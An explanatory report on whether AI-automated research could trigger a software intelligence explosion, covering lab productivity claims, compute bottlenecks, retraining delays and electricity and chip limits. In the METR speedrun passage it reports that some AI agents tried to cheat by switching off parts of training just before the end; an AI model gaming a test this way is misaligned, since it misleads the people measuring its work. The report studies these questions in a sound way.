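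The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code and not its quality. Human review has also become a bottleneck because there is more code to check. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project gets only 1.8 times faster.

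Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers research as well as code. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt, with a person still supervising. A looser category, in which Claude does large chunks of work under close human direction, covers about 90%. The rise is very steep, but it is consistent with a feedback loop either above or below the threshold, because a laboratory can give AI many more tasks without getting results much sooner.

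In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so some of the growth reflects a very low starting point. Still, OpenAI could have used the same chips to run experiments, and it presumably thought coding agents were a better use for them. If other laboratories did the same, the loop would strengthen through the budget share described above.

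Some of Anthropic's evidence concerns research judgement, which people there regard as their remaining advantage over AI. The company deliberately picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for acceleration. On 127 other moments, when the human choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The comparison between the two models is informative, but because of how the moments were chosen, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff.

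### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The most recent evidence is the prospectus (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), concludes that recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the company's core business plan. The prospectus also lists the speed of this process as a risk. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reported Anthropic's warning that its models could advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them.

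Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an amended prospectus, the company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, it also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration straight away.

On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment, announcing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, and explicitly not on what it had observed from current ones. On 9 November, in the system card (a published safety report) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment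 is uncertain". As Zinner says, the two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The announcement is therefore mostly a forecast, from a company that was about to sell shares and had reasons both to impress investors and to warn them of every risk. It deserves some weight because Anthropic can see data that outsiders can't. But even if Anthropic is right, a doubled pace of progress wouldn't show whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, which is the test that Cunningham and colleagues apply. If AI doubled research effort once and then stopped improving the process, progress could run at twice the speed for a while and then slow as ideas got harder to find. A loop could also pass their threshold long before the pace had doubled, because acceleration just above it starts slowly.

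### AI working alone

A controlled test can avoid the problems of polls. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

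METR ran a similar test with a much less impressive result, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked an AI model to estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

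METR then let AI agents work alone on the 78th record, with up to $10,000 per run for the agents and their experiments, to find each agent's expenditure horizon. This is the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value below it, and people are better value above it. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300. METR checked the results and found no real progress from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, while GPT-5.5 made the code about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the ideas were usable in principle but most were minor adjustments. Some agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

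The two tests differ mainly in how much room they leave for improvement. Anthropic cautions that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on the starting code and shouldn't be read as a speed-up for real training. People competing to make the speedrun's code faster had already improved it 78 times. A frontier laboratory's most important code is probably closer to the speedrun's, although a large company also has plenty of code that nobody has found time to improve.

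In generalizing from the speedrun, Cunningham and colleagues mainly calculate the effect of algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training. But AI could also reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. This could push the whole loop over the threshold even if better training algorithms alone did not. In METR's study, though, the agents' progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. If more AI work adds so little, reducing the compute it needs won't help much either.

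METR's cost estimates are very uncertain, and it tested no model newer than Opus 4.8. Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 30.2% on a test of reasoning in unfamiliar game-like environments, up from 1.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. An improvement that large could well carry over to the speedrun. The study also covers only AI working alone, whereas most research at the laboratories combines people and AI. People who know when to use an agent and when to stop could get more from the same budget than people or AI alone, but in METR's earlier experiments the combination sometimes did worse than people alone.

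Anthropic has one example of AI doing well on a more open-ended problem. It asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Like the other tests on which AI has done best, the problem had a clear score. People had chosen it and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

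### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI could therefore become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills that feed back into algorithms narrow capabilities, and the skills that matter for the wider economy broad capabilities. The feedback loop can run on narrow capabilities alone. If AI gets better at speeding up training code, and faster training makes it better still at that task, algorithmic efficiency can accelerate while AI's ability to run a business or treat patients improves at the same pace as before.

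Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain reaches them, and on whether that share falls over time. It could fall because some skills need data that better algorithms can't replace. A program can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, and an AI system can learn from thousands of such checks, but finding out whether a business strategy worked takes much longer. Cunningham and colleagues expect any initial acceleration to be concentrated in areas where answers are easy to check, such as software, mathematics and games.

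The same unevenness could limit the narrow loop. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55%, and making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50%, so overall efficiency can at most double until somebody improves the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, a real acceleration that ends when the unimproved process becomes the obstacle. They think such spurts are likely because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of model training than at others. A few months of rapid progress at one laboratory would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

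So far, what laboratories report about their own work differs widely from what other companies see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This fits with narrow progress, but slow adoption would produce the same answers even if AI were capable of much more.

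A narrow acceleration might also become a broad one. AI that is good only at improving algorithms could discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use them. Either method would greatly reduce the need for data, which limits progress in broader skills. Cunningham and colleagues raise this possibility without estimating how likely it is.

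## Whether a fixed stock of chips stops the loop

If AI could do everything a laboratory's researchers do, research labour would be plentiful. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about half a million tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If AI researchers needed no more computing power than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of people.

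These AI researchers would still have to test their ideas on chips. With a fixed stock, millions of them would share the experimental compute that thousands of people use today. This limit could stop the software loop sooner than any other hardware limit, because it applies even if electricity and materials are abundant.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the usual arguments on both sides. Someone who expects an explosion may accept that AI researchers will eventually be unable to make better use of their experiments, but still expect progress to continue at the fast pace reached by then. A sceptic answers that this pace can't continue, because ideas get harder to find and each advance takes more experiments than the last. Which side is right depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments.

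### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for too little of the other, and complements if each needs the other to be useful. A bakery whose ovens are full gains little from hiring more bakers. Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula. For AI research it looks like this:

R = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research effort, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, each equal to 1 at the start. The weights of ½ make the two inputs equally important. The exponent ρ (rho) is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Many economists instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

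If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With K fixed at 1, effort can therefore never rise above

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

The table shows how many times research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
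| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection in this form with ρ at −0.4, a value based on American factories. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise research effort less than sixfold. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap the increase at anywhere from about 2 times to about 100 times.

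This caps research effort, but capability can keep rising. A laboratory stuck at 5.7 times today's effort would keep finding better algorithms, at first up to 5.7 times as fast as now, then more slowly as ideas got harder to find. But self-sustaining acceleration needs growing effort, which the laboratory would no longer have.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the threshold for an explosion. If labour and compute are substitutes, λ (the return to adding researchers) must still exceed β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find). If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, half of λ must exceed β. If they are complements, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have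 set off an explosion.

### What laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research from how companies respond to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have shifted heavily towards it if it can replace researchers. They should have shifted much less if the two are complements, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan and interpret the experiments. σ is the percentage change in compute per researcher divided by the percentage change in researchers' pay relative to the price of compute.

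Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations. They ran the analysis once with raw research compute as the input, and once with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Under the second measure, a company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training runs can run no more experiments than before.

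| Data used | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments. The same purchases produce opposite answers because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Raw computation got cheaper and companies bought much more of it, as they would if it replaced labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies kept paying for such experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

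Whether a fixed stock of chips stops the loop depends on how large an experiment must be for researchers to learn something from it about the largest models. If it must be nearly as large as a frontier training run, better algorithms don't help. They make the experiment and the large training run more efficient by the same factor, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments.

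Neither column deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which they acknowledge could make that estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the model's nearly perfect fit to the data is weak evidence for the model. The raw-compute result is also fragile, because although they describe their checks as giving similar results, one estimate is 0.89, just across the line from substitutes to complements.

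The later literature hasn't resolved this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They think the limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they find it unclear whether experiments must grow that way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, leaves a full treatment of compute to future work.

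### Ways round the bottleneck

Forethought accepts that compute may become a bottleneck but expects it to matter only late in an explosion. It argues partly that evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. The ratio of labour to capital in factory data varies by a factor of about two, whereas the software loop would raise it by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling of 5.7, but it doesn't suggest that the true ceiling is higher.

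Long-run estimates tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks. The comparison with firms is imperfect because firms that reorganise over decades also replace their machines, which a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips couldn't do.

The more specific replies propose ways to learn more from the same chips. AI researchers could run smaller experiments and extrapolate from them. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as one at full scale, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit on progress once, and to remove that limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating,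 so that the smallest useful experiment kept shrinking.

AI could also choose experiments better, write them with fewer bugs and stop failing ones early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but good judgement could plausibly save a lot of compute. The possible saving is limited by how much compute is wasted now. If nine out of ten experiments are wasted, perfect judgement makes the chips at most ten times as productive.

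Efficiency gains are different, because the loop itself keeps producing them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The input that the objection treats as fixed would then grow along with AI labour. This works only if experiments on models of that capability stay informative as the frontier advances. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments at the end of it than at the start, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. But some of that progress may have come from the growing training runs themselves rather than from new ideas, which would weaken the argument.

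Forethought also notes that some improvements need few compute-heavy experiments, such as better software around a finished model or better training data, and that the loop needs only one such route to stay open. This is a fair correction to a formula in which the scarcest input limits all progress. But these improvements may run out quickly, as Ord argues about the software that surrounds an AI agent.

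Finally, Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times doubtful, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. It bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. It adds that values in this range give nearly the same predictions until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, when labour has grown only a thousandfold, effort is already three times as high with ρ at 0 as with ρ at −0.2.

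The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights, which participants in the debate mostly set at one half each. If compute has weight w, the ceiling is w^(1/ρ). Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, the formula gives a slowdown of 75%. It matches the researchers' answer only if compute has a weight of about 15%, which raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 115. But if the weights are shares of spending and researchers' pay is a third of the total, as in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the ceiling is only 2.8. Someone who fully accepts the exponent from manufacturing could therefore still defend almost any conclusion.

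Based on these replies, Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in less than a year with no new hardware. Forethought chose the range by judgement rather than calculating it. The range doesn't include smaller accelerations that would still be dramatic.

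### Algorithms that need scale

According to one widely used estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They trained small models with and without particular improvements and compared the compute each needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 from multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements they couldn't test brought the total to a factor of about 76.

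Most of the remaining gap seems to come from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The main one was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both to the training runs of 2023 and found that together they multiplied efficiency by about 1,300, compared with 2.6 for everything else they counted.

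Part of measured algorithmic progress is therefore a side effect of buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger transformers that use the same efficient design. Their efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't rise at all against ordinary transformers because nobody has discovered anything new.

A laboratory whose compute stopped growing would keep the gains it already had, but those gains would no longer grow automatically, and further progress would require new ideas. Some of those might be hard to find, since an algorithm that helps only at a scale nobody has tried looks unremarkable in every available test. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on energy, chip supply or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Their result also weakens Forethought's argument, which relies on evidence from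 the past decade, when the largest training runs kept growing.

Gundlach and colleagues reached their result using models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier model. By comparing several sizes, they could see the transformer's advantage growing. So small experiments can reveal which algorithms will do well at scale, at least to people who already know what to look for. But the rule for dividing compute that researchers published in 2020 was wrong partly because they had inferred it from models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 scales.

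Their figures have the same weakness as any long extrapolation, and they say the exact multipliers could be sensitive to how well LSTMs scale. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite another estimate that switching to such models is equivalent to using about ten times the training compute. It's an open question whether such gains also depend on scale.

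### Time to retrain

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training time would slow the loop, starting from training runs of about three months. Its median guess is that, without any delay for training, software would have to double five times before the pace of progress doubled. If the laboratory uses one more doubling to halve the length of its training runs, the trade-off that Eth and Davidson describe, it needs six doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

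Retraining has a larger effect in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. The calculation also assumes that a laboratory gradually shortens its training runs as progress speeds up and can spread a shorter run over enough chips at once.

A second model leaves out the gradual adjustment. In it, AI research becomes fully automated when training still takes 100 days and software progress is already about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how long the model then takes to reach infinity, which only marks the end of the acceleration.

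| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long here, or about twice as long if the first run takes 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter beforehand or laboratories can improve existing models without retraining them. The need to retrain is therefore stronger evidence against an explosion over a weekend than against one over a year or two. Forethought's conclusion is calculated from assumed values, and Chan and colleagues note that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress.

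### How much software alone could yield

Forethought's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* combines these considerations in one simulation. It begins when a laboratory can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The number of chips stays fixed from then on. Software, S, improves according to

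dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

where *a* is a constant, C is the fixed compute for experiments, L is AI labour, which grows in proportion to S, and α is the weight of labour. The effect of an input is then always the same power of that input, so the elasticity of substitution is 1 and research effort has no ceiling.

The simulation draws its main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
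|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of doubling parallel labour, in doublings of the pace | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of runs, software compresses at least three years of AI progress into one year, and in about 20% it compresses at least ten. These are years of overall progress at recent rates, from hardware and software together. Forethought attributes half of that progress to software, so achieving three years of it through software alone takes six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. Forethought thinks thirty years of progress in one year would take a major paradigm change.

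The immediate speed-up accounts for most of the faster progress in a typical run. At the median values, each doubling of software raises the pace by only about 3.5%. The returns also fall steadily as software approaches its limits, and progress starts to slow after a sixth of the distance, when they drop below 1. But eight times the usual software progress is already enough for four years of AI progress in one year, without any further acceleration. The ten-year outcome is much harder to reach and usually requires both high returns and distant limits.

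The distance to the limits is the most speculative input. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. It then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for ways learning could be more efficient than in people, such as better data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints. Forethought calls some of its estimates guesswork and says that nobody should trust the exact results.

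Forethought lowers its estimate of the returns, r, twice to account for fixed hardware. It lowers r from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. The second reduction is close to the effect that Gundlach and colleagues later measured. Forethought finally lowers r to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation.

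A hard ceiling would matter more than either reduction. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, software progress could never exceed 5.7 times today's pace. That allows at most 2.8 years of AI progress in a year, so even unlimited labour would fall just short of the three-year outcome. With ρ at −0.2, multiplying labour by 900 raises effort about tenfold, slightly more than Forethought's median speed-up, and the ceiling of 32 leaves room for another threefold rise. The median run would hardly change, though some of the most extreme runs would disappear. The 60% figure therefore depends heavily on a parameter that nobody has measured for AI research. It also assumes that the supply of chips stops growing, which is unlikely and would bias the figure downward.

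### An experiment that would settle it

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity of substitution.

A suitable trial would give many teams the same task, such as reducing the compute needed to train a language model to a given accuracy, and randomly assign them different amounts of labour and experimental compute. AI agents make this practical because an experimenter can multiply their number at will. The amount of labour has to vary widely for the trial to distinguish between values of ρ. Under the formula, ten times the labour with the same compute multiplies effort by 2.4, 2.8 or 3.2 for ρ at −0.4, −0.2 or 0, and these results are too close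 to distinguish in a noisy trial. With a thousand times the labour, the multiples are 4.9, 10 and 32.

Research effort is hard to observe directly, so it would be easier to measure how much compute a team can replace with labour without getting worse results. With equal weights on labour and compute and ρ at −0.4, no amount of labour makes up for losing more than about 82% of the chips. At −0.2 the limit is about 97%, and at 0 there is no limit. METR's trial on the NanoGPT speedrun came fairly close to this design, but each agent drew on a single budget for its own running costs and its experiments, so the results can't separate the effect of labour from that of compute.

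The trial would also have to test the best ideas on much larger models. If the ideas that work best at a thousandth of frontier scale also work best at full scale, the raw-compute estimate is the better guide, and a fixed stock of chips may not stop the loop for a long time. If the ranking changes, the estimate based on near-frontier experiments is more accurate. Only the largest companies have enough chips to run this test. They also have records that outsiders lack, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

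## How far electricity and hardware can grow

Real laboratories can add to their stock of chips. The world's supply of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, and companies are building power plants to run it. According to the resource argument, this growth must slow and eventually stop, and self-improvement must level off with it.

### The argument at its strongest

Every computation takes energy and hardware. Better algorithms need fewer operations for the same task, and better chips use less energy per operation, but nobody knows how to reduce either to zero. The supply of chips and electricity therefore limits how much AI can run at any one time. More intelligence doesn't remove this limit by itself. An AI system might design an excellent power plant in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to get a permit, wait for the turbines and build the plant.

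Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later turned to brain research, made this argument briefly in a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* survey. He said that computers can only get so big and so fast, so self-improving machines would reach the same limits that people would have reached anyway, and "we'd just get there a bit faster". He concluded that there would be no singularity.

Hawkins is right that growth can't continue forever, but his conclusion depends on how far away the limits are and how much faster "a bit faster" is. If machines took two years to get where people would have got in two hundred, they would end up in the same place, but people would have very little time to predict or control what happened on the way. Most definitions of a singularity would cover such a case.

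Shortages can limit how fast electricity and hardware grow, because power lines and factories take years to build. There is also a limit to how far they can grow, because the Earth receives only so much energy. The limit on speed can slow AI today even if the final level is very high, while the limit on the final level may not matter for decades. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns the speed of growth.

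### Electricity and computing capacity in 2026

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 for AI and everything else. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW), and 1.5% of the world's electricity demand. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3% of world demand.

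AI accounts for much of the growth. Electricity use rose by 50% in 2025 at AI-focused data centres and by 17% at all data centres, while world demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their use by 2030. Tripling in five years means growing by about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate.

The agency expects this slowdown because of bottlenecks in electricity and chip manufacturing. It says these have made faster near-term growth less likely, despite the boom in investment. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article about the agency's 2026 report, notes that the agency's projection for 2030 has barely changed from the 945 terawatt-hours it gave a year earlier. The agency thinks growth could be faster after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks.

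The largest individual sites now use as much electricity as cities. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November:

| Site | Power available to computing equipment |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic and Amazon) | 1,037 megawatts |
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts |
| Stargate Abilene (OpenAI) | 824 megawatts |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

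Computing capacity has grown much faster than electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The chips would draw over 10 GW, not counting the rest of each server or the buildings that house them.

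Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. The 3.3 figure describes growth in the total stock rather than in new additions, but if additions keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the total will settle at that rate too. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

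More efficient chips explain part of the gap between computing and electricity. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold, so each watt supported about a third more computation. If the whole industry gains a third every year, the IEA's projected 25% growth in electricity would let AI computing grow by

1.25 × 1.33 ≈ 1.7 times a year

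That is about 13-fold growth in five years, compared with almost 100-fold at 2.5 times a year. This rough estimate is probably too low. For 2025, the same calculation gives a doubling, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the stock of computing power tripled. Some chips may not have been running yet, or the IEA's category may leave out some of the electricity that AI uses. Still, the gap between 13-fold and 100-fold is so wide that either growth in computing is about to slow a lot or the electricity projection is too low.

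### How long each part takes to expand

A new data centre needs power, a connection to the grid, chips, memory and money. It can't run until the slowest of these arrives.

The grid is often the slowest part to expand. The IEA reported in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. It estimated that these problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. It also noted that some places have paused approvals for new data centres while grid operators work through a backlog of requests.

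Many American developers therefore plan to generate their own electricity from gas. This avoids the wait for a grid connection, but orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a new turbine now takes about five years to arrive. A data centre with its own plant also needs spare capacity to keep the power on when equipment breaks down and to handle the load from AI, which can swing by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. It expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants by 2030, mostly in the United States.

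Shortages in the chip industry can hold back AI companies even when they have enough electricity. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. This memory became scarce in late 2025 and early 2026, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

| Part | State in 2026 | Time to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines | long queues for connections | 4 to 8 years |
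| Gas turbines | orders up 70% in a year | about 5 years |
| Transformers | waits have doubled | 2 to 3 years |
| High-end memory | shortage until at least the end of 2027 | 1 to 2 years |
| Capital | spending close to exceeding cash flow | depends on investors |

Raising money has no fixed lead time, but funding could run short very suddenly. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. Their spending exceeds what the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas (Kauf, 2026, *Key questions on energy and AI*). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies must draw on savings, borrow or sell shares,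 so the pace of growth depends on whether investors still expect AI to be profitable. A fall in the stock market could slow the expansion sooner than any shortage of electricity.

Companies also announce much more than they build. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 campuses of over 100 megawatts announced since 2021. The latest proposals call for a record amount of power, 80% of it in North America. The IEA expects some projects never to go ahead. It checked satellite images of American data-centre projects with their own gas plants and found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. Announced capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much AI will be able to run in 2030.

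Growth can still be fast despite long waits if companies order enough turbines five years ahead, but supply can't respond quickly to a surprise. Forethought's estimates of how long a software explosion would last mostly run from several months to a few years. If one began tomorrow, a turbine ordered the same day would probably arrive after it was over. Until then, laboratories would have their existing chips and whatever was already on order. Those orders could still add a lot, since the total was growing two- or threefold a year.

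### Trends that must bend

The agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which is slightly more than a doubling every year. Suppose Colossus 2 kept doubling its power at that pace, starting from about 0.95 GW. If data centres used 485 terawatt-hours and this was 1.5% of the world's electricity, the world used about 32,000 terawatt-hours, or 3,700 GW on average. The number of doublings needed to reach that is

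log₂(3,700 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 12

If the trend continued for about 12 years, a single data centre would use as much electricity as the whole world does today. Growth must slow before then, regardless of how intelligence works.

The result is similar for spending, which would pass $100 trillion in 2035 if it grew by 75% every year from $400 billion in 2025. That is close to the value of everything the world now produces in a year.

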